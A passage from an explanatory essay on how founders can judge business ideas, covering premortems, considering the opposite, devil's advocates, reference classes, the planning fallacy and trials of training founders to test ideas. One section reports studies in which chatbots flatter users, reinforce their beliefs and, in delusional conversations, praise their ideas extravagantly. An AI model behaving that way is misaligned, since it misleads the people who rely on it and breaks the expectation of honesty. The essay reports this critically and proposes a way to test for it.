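Other people may bear part of the loss too. Bezos was comfortable with the idea of failing, but his parents invested $300,000 after he warned them of a 70% chance of failure. According to the Academy of Achievement, this was a substantial part of their life savings. Quoting modest odds doesn't make someone careful with other people's money. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Galef's book adds Sam Bankman-Fried, who had put his chances of success at 20% to 25%, to the list of founders who thought they would probably fail. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the year after the book came out, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

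### Counting excitement when choosing work

If excitement does make a person work harder, she can openly count it as a factor in her decision. Suppose the nurse has a dull idea with a 12% chance of success if she sees it through, and an exciting one with a 10% chance. She thinks she has a 50% chance of sticking with the dull idea and a 90% chance of sticking with the exciting one. Her overall chances of success are then 6% and 9%, so she should choose the exciting idea, although it has less merit.

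She has used her excitement once, to estimate her own persistence. If she also raised the 10% because the idea felt so promising, she would be counting the excitement twice. Her persistence is also easier to check than a feeling about the idea's merit, because she can look back at how many exciting projects she finished and how many she dropped after a month.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes being motivated by a cause's merit. In *Excited altruism*, a 2013 GiveWell blog post, he responds to critics who had told effective altruists that people who choose causes by calculation would not be fully committed to them. Karnofsky writes that he can't say how excited he is about a cause without asking how important it is and whether other funders already support it, and that he would lose interest if he thought he could do more good elsewhere. He says this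 excitement drove "the all-nighters that started GiveWell" and doubts that he could have worked as hard on anything else.

Karnofsky's excitement should be better evidence than most people's, because it depends on facts about the cause and would fade if they changed. But the post is his own account of his feelings. Importance is also hard to judge, and he could be excited by a cause that only seemed neglected. One commenter, by contrast, said he found it far more satisfying to help people in person, and gave to distant strangers because his reason overrode his feelings.

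In the comments, Karnofsky says the argument that people should do what they are passionate about has something to it but is "not fully right". When another reader asks what he would do if he lost his passion for GiveWell and became passionate about a soup kitchen, he says the decision would be tough and he might well choose the soup kitchen. He evidently gives motivation real weight without treating it as proof of importance.

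Someone who isn't yet excited by an important project has less reason to reject it than this suggests. Founders in Gielnik's study became more passionate after putting in effort, so the nurse's 50% chance of sticking with the dull idea might rise once she made some progress.

### Judging first and committing afterwards

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's work suggests that a person can be accurate and enthusiastic at different times. People who are still deciding whether to pursue a goal are in what he calls a deliberative mindset, and they weigh both sides fairly evenly. Once they have decided and are planning when, where and how to act, they are in an implemental mindset, which makes them more optimistic and more attentive to information that helps them act.

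Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney tested this in *Effects of Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets on Illusion of Control* (1989). People judged how much control they had over a light that came on regardless of what they did. When it came on often, those in an implemental mindset thought they had more control than those in a deliberative one. In *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions* (1995), Taylor and Gollwitzer found that weighing an unmade decision also reduced people's inflated views of themselves for a while.

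David Armor and Taylor later studied performance in *The Effects of Mindset on Behavior* (2003). They had people either weigh whether to take part in a scavenger hunt or plan how they would do it. The planners expected to do better, and they did. This is some of the most direct evidence that a hopeful frame of mind can improve results, but planning would help in a scavenger hunt even if it didn't make people more hopeful.

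The replication evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Later studies have mostly tested the theory on new tasks instead of repeating the original experiments exactly, and many used small samples. When a study with a new task fails, researchers can blame the task and leave the result unpublished, so a run of published successes is less reassuring than it looks. It is also unclear whether the results apply to founders, who have to keep going for years, because the experiments changed people's outlook for only minutes.

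The order of the two stages seems to matter. In *Pre- Versus Postdecisional Deliberation and Goal Commitment* (2012), Gergana Nenkov and Gollwitzer found that when people had already decided on a goal, asking them to weigh its pros and cons made them defensive and more committed to it. If the nurse lists the pros and cons the week after she resigns, doing so may only strengthen her resolve.

Even if the laboratory effects turn out to be small, it helps to judge an idea before committing to it. People need the estimate when they decide whether to commit, and optimism that develops afterwards can't distort that decision. It can still distort the next one, such as whether to put in more money after a bad year.

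### When to criticise a rough idea

Someone who takes all this seriously may start criticising ideas the moment they appear. Elizabeth Van Nostrand warns against that in *Butterfly Ideas*. In her analogy, you show a friend a butterfly to demonstrate flight, and the friend crushes it, then points to the broken wings as proof that butterflies can't fly. A new idea often has obvious faults that its owner could fix in a few days, but a sharp critic may lead them to abandon it before then.

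Her remedy is to say "this is a butterfly idea" before describing one. Friends then know that she wants help developing the idea, that they can explore it without agreeing with it, and that agreeing would not commit anyone to acting on it. She has these conversations only with close friends, because people in large groups tend to read without full attention and respond to a simplified version.

In *Fragile Ideas*, the legal scholar Baude similarly thinks that scholars, especially new ones, need space to work on ideas before others judge them, as well as ways to filter out bad ideas. A correct criticism can also do harm. In *My supervillain origin story*, a researcher admits to being too hard on other people's "usefully wrong" ideas, which explain a real observation with a faulty assumption.

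How long to delay criticism depends on how much time the delay takes and how valuable the ideas it saves might be. Suppose the nurse has ten rough ideas, one of them good, and that immediate criticism would make her drop a good idea half the time. If she first spends a weekend improving each one, she will drop a good idea only 10% of the time. The ten weekends save 0.4 of a good idea on average, so she spends 25 weekends for each good idea saved. That is little time to spend on a business that could support her for years, but a lot for a better way to label the medicine cupboard.

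Some ideas deserve more protection than others. Graham (2021), in *Crazy New Ideas*, says that most implausible-sounding ideas are bad and that people could safely dismiss them. He makes an exception for ideas from reasonable people who are experts in the field, because they know how implausible their ideas sound and propose them anyway. The exception would cover the nurse's odd idea about night shifts but not her odd idea about hospital finance.

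In Van Nostrand's own example, the critic was right. A friend proposed something that would have required a lot from her, and she began to argue. The friend told her to stop ruining their dreams, so she calmed down and they talked at length about what the friend wanted. Within a week the evidence had confirmed all her objections and they dropped the plan, but she had learned what her friend cared about. The delay did little harm because neither of them had acted on the idea in the meantime, though she says the discussion was so demanding that she would have had it only with a very close friend.

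But sheltering an idea from criticism can make it harder to give up, because the nurse will grow more attached to it as she works on it. Friends who have agreed to encourage her will also make her more excited, and their encouragement isn't evidence that the idea is good, because she asked for it. She could ask them for a week of encouragement and tell them before it starts which evening she wants to hear their objections.

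## Arguing against a plan before committing to it

On the evening she has set aside for objections, the nurse should ask her friends and herself to make the case against the plan, rather than just to be fair about it. A person who wants a plan to work can feel entirely fair while looking only for reasons to believe in it. Psychologists have tested exercises that make people argue against their own view. The best known are considering the opposite and the premortem, and she could finish either in an hour.

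### Considering the opposite

Two sets of experiments from the early 1980s suggest a version that one person can do alone:

1. Write down the claim the plan depends on, such as "hospitals will pay for this software", and the chance that it is true.
2. Go through the evidence and ask of each item, "Would I find this as convincing if it pointed the other way?"
3. Write the two or three best reasons why the claim could be false, and leave out the reasons in its favour.
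4. Estimate the chance again.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested the idea behind the second step. Two of the three researchers had helped run the capital punishment experiment, in which students faulted the study they disagreed with. Their two experiments, with 150 people, looked at how people weigh fresh evidence on a social issue and how they test a first impression of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This makes sense if people already think they are being fair, because telling them to be fair then gives them nothing new to do.

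The third step comes from *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), which used general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions and said how sure they were of each answer. For ten more questions, they listed every reason they could find for and against both possible answers before choosing one.

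Without the lists, people were right 63% of the time but 72% sure on average. With the lists, they were right 67% of the time and 70% sure, so their overconfidence fell from about 9 percentage points to 3. Everyone wrote the lists in the second half, so practice could have helped, but a later experiment found no improvement from one set of questions to the next under the same instructions. The lists clearly improved calibration. People also seemed to get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but that could have been due to chance. The exercise may therefore do more to lower the nurse's forecast for her company than to help her choose among her ideas.

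In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against the chosen answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a reason in favour of their answer had almost no effect on people's calibration, probably because they were already thinking of one. Only the group that wrote a reason against their answer improved by a statistically significant amount, and by less than in the first experiment. People also found it hard to write reasons against their answers. Of the 66 who had to, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour.

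Koriat and colleagues were surprised that writing one reason of each kind did not clearly help. They noticed that the reason against often only qualified the reason in favour. The nurse might write that hospitals badly need her software, and then that a few may be slow to pay. The difference between the two groups is uncertain, however, because their calibration scores improved by the same amount and only one improvement was statistically significant. Omitting the reasons in favour is still sensible, since writing them had no benefit.

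Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later extended the method to experts. They studied anchoring, in which a figure people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, and found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by the figure if they first listed arguments against it. The nurse's first guess at her sales could anchor every later version of her budget, so she should list reasons why it might be too high before she revises it. *Known Unknowns* (2015), a paper on overconfidence, also lists considering the alternative as a technique that tends to improve calibration.

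But few people care about questions like where the Sabines lived, and no one in these experiments had to argue against a plan they had staked their savings on. A founder has much more reason to do the exercise badly.

### The premortem

In a premortem, planners imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommends it because people who have doubts about a project are often reluctant to mention them during planning. It has five steps:

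1. The leader explains the plan to the team.
2. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep back out of politeness.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

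Klein gives the example of a team developing software for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone identified causes more correctly. Klein cited their paper as evidence that treating an outcome as something that has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, and people often say that a premortem makes teams 30%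 better at foreseeing why a project will fail. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the paper supports only the narrower claim about the number of reasons.

If the nurse would normally think of ten reasons her plan could fail, she might think of thirteen in a premortem. The extra three could include the one that would have ruined her, or they could all be unlikely events, such as a flood, a strike or a lawsuit. Still, treating the failure as certain may help because she then has to look for a cause. If she only asked whether the plan could fail, she could answer "probably not" and stop there.

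A 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes, provides better evidence about quality. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, and to suggest changes. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

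The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested more effective changes. They were also better at finding the unlikely but potentially catastrophic risks that had been missed in the real project on which the researchers based the scenario. But 101 people make at most 25 teams, or about a dozen for each method. The participants also knew a lot about engineering projects. A premortem among nurses may accurately list many things that could go wrong on a ward but miss problems with how hospitals approve spending.

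Most other trials have measured confidence. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. After students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students assess a university's plan to respond to a security breach by making everyone change their password. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group differed in confidence from the students who did the unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, they lost about as much confidence doing the premortem alone as in groups. With so few students, the experiment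 could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives the nurse some reason to think she can do a useful premortem alone.

Lowering confidence helps only if people were too confident, and neither trial compared confidence with how plans turned out. The size of the drop matters too. If the nurse gives her company an 80% chance when the real chance is 10%, a premortem that lowers her estimate to 65% leaves most of the error.

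### Why a long list can backfire

Looking for ten objections to a plan can be less useful than looking for three. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily reasons for it come to mind, so struggling to find ten objections can convince them that few exist.

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) showed this with hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was always likely. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Most also read who had won, and the researchers varied the winner. Some then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated what chance of winning they would have given the winner if they had not known the result.

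| What students did | Average chance given to the winner |
|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 48% |
| Learned who won and listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned who won and listed two ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
| Learned who won and listed ten ways it could have gone differently | 68% |

Students in the last group wrote far more arguments against the result than anyone else, yet found it the most inevitable. They thought of about nine of the ten on average, and rated the task as much harder than students who listed two did. An earlier experiment supports the idea that this difficulty made the result seem more inevitable. People who recalled twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, but the pattern reversed when they could blame the difficulty on distracting background music.

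The effect also occurs when people look ahead. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) asked 227 psychology students about a real exam. Four weeks before it, students who had listed nothing rated their chance of success at 8.2 on average on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.9 for those who had listed three ways they might do badly. Among other students asked a few minutes before the exam, the average was 7.0 for those who had listed nothing and 8.0 for those who had tried to list twelve ways they might do badly.

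Listing three ways they might fail also made the students' plans more realistic. The researchers combined when students expected to finish studying and how long they expected to study into one measure in days. Four weeks before the exam, students who had listed nothing averaged 4.4 days. Students asked just before the exam what they had actually done averaged 0.3. The average forecast was 1.1 days among students who listed three ways to fail and 4.5 among those who listed twelve. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

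These results seem to conflict with the first experiment on the Sabines and similar questions, in which people listed every reason they could find and became better calibrated. But those people had no quota. They wrote about three reasons per question in total, and nobody wrote more than four of any one kind, so they probably stopped before the task became hard. Klein also sets no number when he asks people to write down every reason for a failure.

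The nurse should therefore think of two or three serious objections and stop when they no longer come easily. If she wants a longer list of risks, she can ask five people for three each. If she still gets stuck, it helps to remember that ten objections to any plan are hard to write. She could check this by trying to list ten reasons why a bankrupt company was bound to fail. If she can think of only six, then finding only six objections to her own plan is no reason to feel safe.

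But two or three objections may not be enough to remove a bias. In the war experiment, students who listed two rated the winner's victory as slightly less likely than those who listed none did, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the others favour. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

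The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues asked whether a devil's advocate is as useful as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others also favoured a low amount. A third person either agreed or argued for a high amount. When the third person disagreed, the participant learned either that this was the person's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, and the dissenter's were identical in both versions.

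Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard the devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for the view they already held, while the sincere dissenter did more to make people consider other possibilities. A later study compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose own view nobody knew. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any other group.

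Part of the difference could be reasonable. Like the clever arguer with the two boxes, a devil's advocate starts from a fixed conclusion, so the nurse can learn only from his arguments. If an experienced hospital manager sincerely thinks the company will fail, her opinion is evidence too. But this can't explain why a devil's advocate did worse even when he believed what he was saying. Perhaps when people know someone is playing a part, they try to answer his objections and stop asking whether he is right.

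*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports similar results from an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, everyone had privately preferred the same option, while in others one person had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they favoured, and real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent this.

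Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. They were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice if their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also acted as devil's advocate. So a group that already has a real dissenter may still gain from appointing a devil's advocate.

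A premortem is partly a rule of this kind, because it asks everyone to criticise the plan. But many of the objections, like the one about the laptops, will be sincere ones that people had kept to themselves. If the nurse wants a sincere dissenter, she could describe the company to several people who know hospitals and talk at length with the one who likes it least.

### Friends and strangers

There seems to be no good experiment on whether friends or strangers make better critics of a plan. A friend knows more about the nurse and will give her more time, but may not want to disappoint her. A stranger who works in hospital purchasing has less reason to be kind and may know more about what hospitals buy.

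The odds rule suggests she should treat their praise and their criticism differently. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and typical friends and strangers respond at the invented rates below.

| Critic | Praises a good idea | Praises a bad idea | Chance of merit after praise | Chance of merit after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |

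The friend's praise is almost no evidence that an idea is good, because she would praise most bad ideas too. But her criticism is slightly stronger evidence than the stranger's, because she is so reluctant to criticize. If she says that she is "a bit unsure about the hospitals", the nurse should ask her to say more.

She can also ask questions that polite people find easier to answer honestly. She could ask friends to imagine that the company has failed and explain why, which gives them permission to criticise it. Or she could describe three ideas without revealing her favourite and ask which is weakest, because even someone who praises all three has to put one last.

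### Flattering chatbots

A founder can ask a chatbot about hospital purchasing at midnight and get a somewhat informed answer, but the answer may be too kind. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research on founders, describes a feedback loop in which a founder's beliefs shape her questions and the chatbot's answers reinforce those beliefs.

Experiments show that such answers can change how sure people are. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies of conflicts between people, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them rated their own behaviour about one point more right than those whose chatbot did not, and they were less willing to repair the relationship. In the other, participants read a single reply about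 an imaginary conflict, and the gap in ratings was about two points.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) comes closer to testing a plan, because more than 500 people had to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot made people more confident and less likely to find the rule, much like one instructed to confirm their guesses.

Users may not notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a more flattering and a less flattering version of a chatbot, and most did not recognise the flattery. When the more flattering version offered no alternative ideas, one participant blamed their own failure to ask open-ended questions. Another rated the less flattering version as unreliable after it corrected a mistaken theory.

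The most extreme examples of flattery are in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user. One told a user that an idea was "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Most conversations are nothing like these, and the amount of flattery differs between models, so the nurse should test the chatbot she uses.

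*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a method the nurse could copy. For each of 30 decisions, the researchers wrote two opening messages, one leaning each way, and counted how many of a chatbot's points supported the person's leaning and how many opposed it. The nurse could describe her company in one conversation as a plan she is keen on, and in a new one as a plan she is inclined to drop. If the chatbot agrees with her leaning both times, its agreement isn't evidence for or against the company. Its specific objections may still be useful, because she can check them.

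### Objections that are easy to answer

All these methods depend on the quality of the objections, and someone who wants to go ahead can raise only weak ones. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, but it also led them to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Luck does decide many basketball games, but it is a poor explanation for giving up on a health goal. Those who imagined failure were also no more likely than other participants to do anything to improve their results.

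People who write down a strong objection to their own answer may be about as sure of it as people who write down a weak one. In the first of Koriat and colleagues' experiments, people listed reasons for and against their answers. This lowered their confidence in general, but their confidence in an answer had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for it and about zero with the strength of the first reason they gave against it.

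Suppose the nurse does a premortem and writes that a competitor might appear, that the website could look amateurish and that she might get tired. She can answer all three objections in ten minutes. To check whether she has chosen only easy ones, she can write beside each objection the chance of success she would give the company if it were true. An amateurish website might lower her estimate from 60% to 58%, whereas learning that ward managers have no budget for software might lower it to 5%. If none of her objections would lower it by much, she has probably avoided the serious ones.

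But she has to estimate those figures herself, and she can skew them too. She may then resign from the hospital feeling more confident than before, because she can truthfully tell her family that she has considered everything that could go wrong.

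## Base rates, tests and conditions for stopping

A founder who writes her own objections also decides how seriously to take them, but she has less control over how other people's projects turned out or whether a customer pays. Suppose a receptionist at a dental clinic has an idea for software that fills cancelled appointments by texting patients who want an earlier one. Before telling anyone, she writes down the date, an excitement score of 9 out of 10, and her forecast of a 60% chance of having a company with revenue in five years. With a written record, she can't later persuade herself that she had doubts all along.

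### The outside view

In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school curriculum about judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curricula how long similar teams had taken from the same point. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly worse than average.

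Kahneman and Dan Lovallo tell this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), where they distinguish two ways of forecasting. The inside view starts from the details of the plan. The outside view starts from the results of similar past projects, called the reference class. The expert had the information he needed for an outside view, but he didn't use it until Kahneman asked.

No one on the team disputed the new forecast or acted on it. They finished the curriculum about eight years later, but it apparently "never saw daylight", according to a comment on *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a LessWrong post that reprints the passage.

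In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman says that the accuracy of the expert's figures was surely a fluke and is no evidence for the method. He argues more generally that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough answer, which people can then adjust using the details of the case. For example, a guess at a woman's height should start from the average for women in her city, and go higher if her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team.

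The inside view can be far from that starting point. Another McKinsey Quarterly article describes a group of investors whose median expected return on a project was more than double the return on the most similar past investments.

### Choosing a reference class

Nobody seems to have counted the scheduling companies that dental receptionists have founded, so she has to look at wider groups.

| Projects | What counts as success | Share that succeeded |
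|---|---|---|
| Canadian inventions whose inventors paid for an assessment | Made a profit | 3% at most |
| Early business projects in two Italian trials | Became a company with revenue after about five years | About 10% |
| American startups | Survived seven years | Less than 20% |
| American businesses founded in 1996 | Survived six years | Less than half |

The Canadian inventions and the businesses founded in 1996 appeared earlier, in the research on founders. The figure for startups comes from Innovation Growth Lab's *Should I train entrepreneurs on how to make better decisions under uncertainty*. The Italian figure combines two results from *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024). Of 382 projects, 60 had become companies about five years later, and 22 of the 34 companies with known results had revenue. If the other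 26 companies had revenue at the same rate, about 10% of the projects became companies with revenue.

With such a wide range, a founder who wants to go ahead can pick whichever reference class supports that decision. The receptionist can avoid this by choosing the class before she looks up its success rate. The American figures describe existing businesses, but she has only an idea. None of the Italian projects had revenue at the start and most had no prototype, so she starts from their 10% success rate. That rate may be too high for her idea, because all those founders received training and any revenue counted as success.

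Founders whose idea seems too new to have a reference class can look for one in their own situation. McKinsey Quarterly gives the example of EMI, the Beatles' record company, which in the 1970s bet heavily on a new medical scanner. The bet went badly, though the scanner's inventor later won a Nobel Prize. The scanner was new, but other companies had also had good technology and little experience of selling medical equipment. Similarly, even if nobody has written software quite like the receptionist's, plenty of people without sales experience have tried to sell software to small clinics.

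A more closely matched comparison group usually has fewer cases. If she finds five very similar companies and one of them succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. She would do better to keep the 10% and use the five companies to learn what tends to go wrong.

### The planning fallacy

People also fail to use the outside view when the reference class is their own past. They commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year thesis. On average, the students expected to take another 34 days, but those who finished took 55. Four still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half met even the date they had predicted assuming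 "everything went as poorly as it possibly could".

Yet the forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the actual times. Students who expected to take longer than others generally did, so their forecasts, like the conference authors' forecasts, discriminated well but were badly calibrated.

In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment, due in one or two weeks. Before forecasting when they would finish, some students recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. Others did this and then described a plausible way the same thing could happen again.

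| Before forecasting | Forecast | Actual time | Average size of error | Finished by the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling the past made little difference unless students connected it to the new assignment. Students who made the connection were not too optimistic on average, but their individual forecasts were no more accurate, because they were too long about as often as too short. Like listing reasons against one's answer, the exercise mainly helps with calibration.

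Students who finished late tended to blame something temporary that applied only to that assignment. Each excuse may have been true, but someone who has been late ten times for ten different reasons should expect to be late again for some new reason, even if she can't say what it will be. In another experiment, people predicting when someone else would finish made more use of that person's past, and they overestimated how long the work would take.

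Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* advises people to ask how long similar projects have taken and accept the answer, ignoring whatever seems special about their own. This can mislead people when the past projects aren't similar enough. In the computer assignment, students said they usually finished about one day before a deadline, but they finished this short task about four days before it. A prediction based on their usual record would have been too pessimistic, perhaps because most of their past assignments had taken longer than an hour.

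### Training founders to test their ideas

A founder can improve on a base rate by testing her own idea. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020) reported a randomised trial of training in such testing, with 116 Italian startups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three more, for a total of 759 firms.

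All the founders attended the same number of sessions on the same topics, including how to describe a business model, interview customers, run surveys and compare two versions of a product. Each instructor taught both groups. Founders in the control group used these methods however they liked. Those in the treatment group learned to use them in a fixed order:

1. State a theory of why customers will value the product.
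2. Derive hypotheses from it that could turn out to be false.
3. Test each hypothesis.
4. Compare the results with the theory, and keep, change or abandon the idea.

A founder in London who sold consumer electronics had a theory that customers know little about technology and only want to solve a particular problem. He predicted that products would sell better if he advertised them as solutions, and tested this by advertising some memory cards as the answer for specific devices. They sold much better than the cards he advertised in the usual way, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

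Research assistants then phoned the founders about once a month, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere. By the end, 34% of all firms had terminated their projects. The table shows how much more likely firms in the treatment group were to terminate their projects, and how much higher their average revenue was.

| Trial | Firms | Extra chance of termination | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
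| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 points | €10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 points | €1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 points | €3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 points | €12,228 |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 points | €6,999 |

The effect on termination is fairly convincing, since it had the same direction in all four trials and is very unlikely to be due to chance when they are taken together. Termination also happened about 2.7 weeks earlier among trained founders. They were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one major change to their product or customers, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. The larger sample did not support the first trial's suggestion that training simply led to more changes.

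The revenue result is weaker. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million. With about 380 firms in each group, that firm alone raised its group's average by about €3,900, more than half the reported effect. Camuffo and colleagues found the overall difference statistically significant (p = 0.03), but their margin of error depends on treating founders who shared an instructor and a type of training as a cluster. Because revenue varied so much, a simple comparison of the two averages would have a larger standard error, about €6,000, and a gap of €7,000 could then easily be chance.

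### Whether founders stopped the right projects

Stopping more projects doesn't by itself show better judgement. Founders who tossed a coin would have stopped half their projects, more than the trained founders did. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that training makes founders search more efficiently but also doubt their ideas more, so they demand a higher chance of success before going on. If so, they would stop some good projects along with the bad ones.

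Coali and colleagues studied this using the second Milan trial and the Turin trial, in which 45.3% of trained founders and 31.8% of the control group stopped. Throughout the trials, founders estimated how valuable their project would be and how likely they were to stop. Eight weeks into the course, trained founders had lowered their estimates of value, while the control group's had hardly changed. Trained founders who later stopped had raised their estimated chance of stopping early on, whereas founders in the control group who later stopped had at first lowered theirs.

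This shows that training aligned founders' forecasts with their decisions, but the decisions could still have been wrong. Coali and colleagues checked this in two ways, but neither check is strong evidence. Trained founders were no more likely than the others to have abandoned a project with outside funding, but each group had abandoned only one such project. Coali and colleagues also had two consultants score the original pitches without knowing what had happened to the projects. The projects that trained founders dropped did not score significantly higher than those the control group dropped. But the scores also didn't differ clearly between dropped and surviving projects, or between funded and unfunded ones, so they may have been a poor measure of merit.

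The follow-up about five years later is better evidence. By then the control group had stopped more of its projects, 82% compared with 76%. Of the 190 trained founders, 36 had turned their project into a company, compared with 24 of the 192 others. If training had merely made founders pessimistic, it should have led to fewer companies. But the difference in the number of companies was statistically significant only after adjusting for founders' characteristics. The researchers also reached 81% of the trained founders by phone but only 67% of the others, and had to search online for the rest. Training may also have helped founders run their companies, so some of the extra companies may reflect better execution rather than better choices.

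There is some newer evidence, mostly from the same network of researchers. *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of training for agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania. According to Coali and colleagues, those who learned to form a theory before collecting evidence performed better in the short term than those who learned only to collect evidence. *What Happens When Entrepreneurs Think Like Scientists* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 132 startups, trained founders relied less on personal connections when recruiting and looked for managerial skills more often. *A scientific and sustainable approach to business decision making* (Segantini, 2025) registers a replication in Uruguay, which should show whether the results hold in a less certain economy.

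### A test for the dental software

The receptionist can use the same four steps without taking a course. Her theory is that clinics lose money when patients cancel late and will pay to fill the gaps. She writes down what has to be true for the company to work, and how likely each part is:

| Assumption | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Clinics have many gaps from late cancellations | 95% |
| Enough patients will accept an earlier appointment by text | 80% |
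| Her software can connect to the calendars clinics already use | 70% |
| Clinic owners will pay €80 a month | 25% |

If the four assumptions are independent, her own figures give a 13% chance that all of them are true, but she had forecast a 60% chance of success. She first tests the assumption most likely to fail, which is that owners will pay. Without writing any software, she picks 20 clinics at random from a directory and asks each owner for a €50 refundable deposit towards a trial. A deposit is better evidence than a compliment because an owner who is only being polite is unlikely to pay one.

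Before she starts, she has to decide what the answers will mean. She guesses that each owner has a 20% chance of paying if the company is a good idea, and a 5% chance if it is a bad one. By the odds rule, each deposit multiplies her odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84. Three deposits and 17 refusals would move her odds from 1:9 (a 10% chance) to about 0.38:1 (a 28% chance).

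| Deposits from 20 clinics | Chance of merit, starting from 10% | Chance of merit, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
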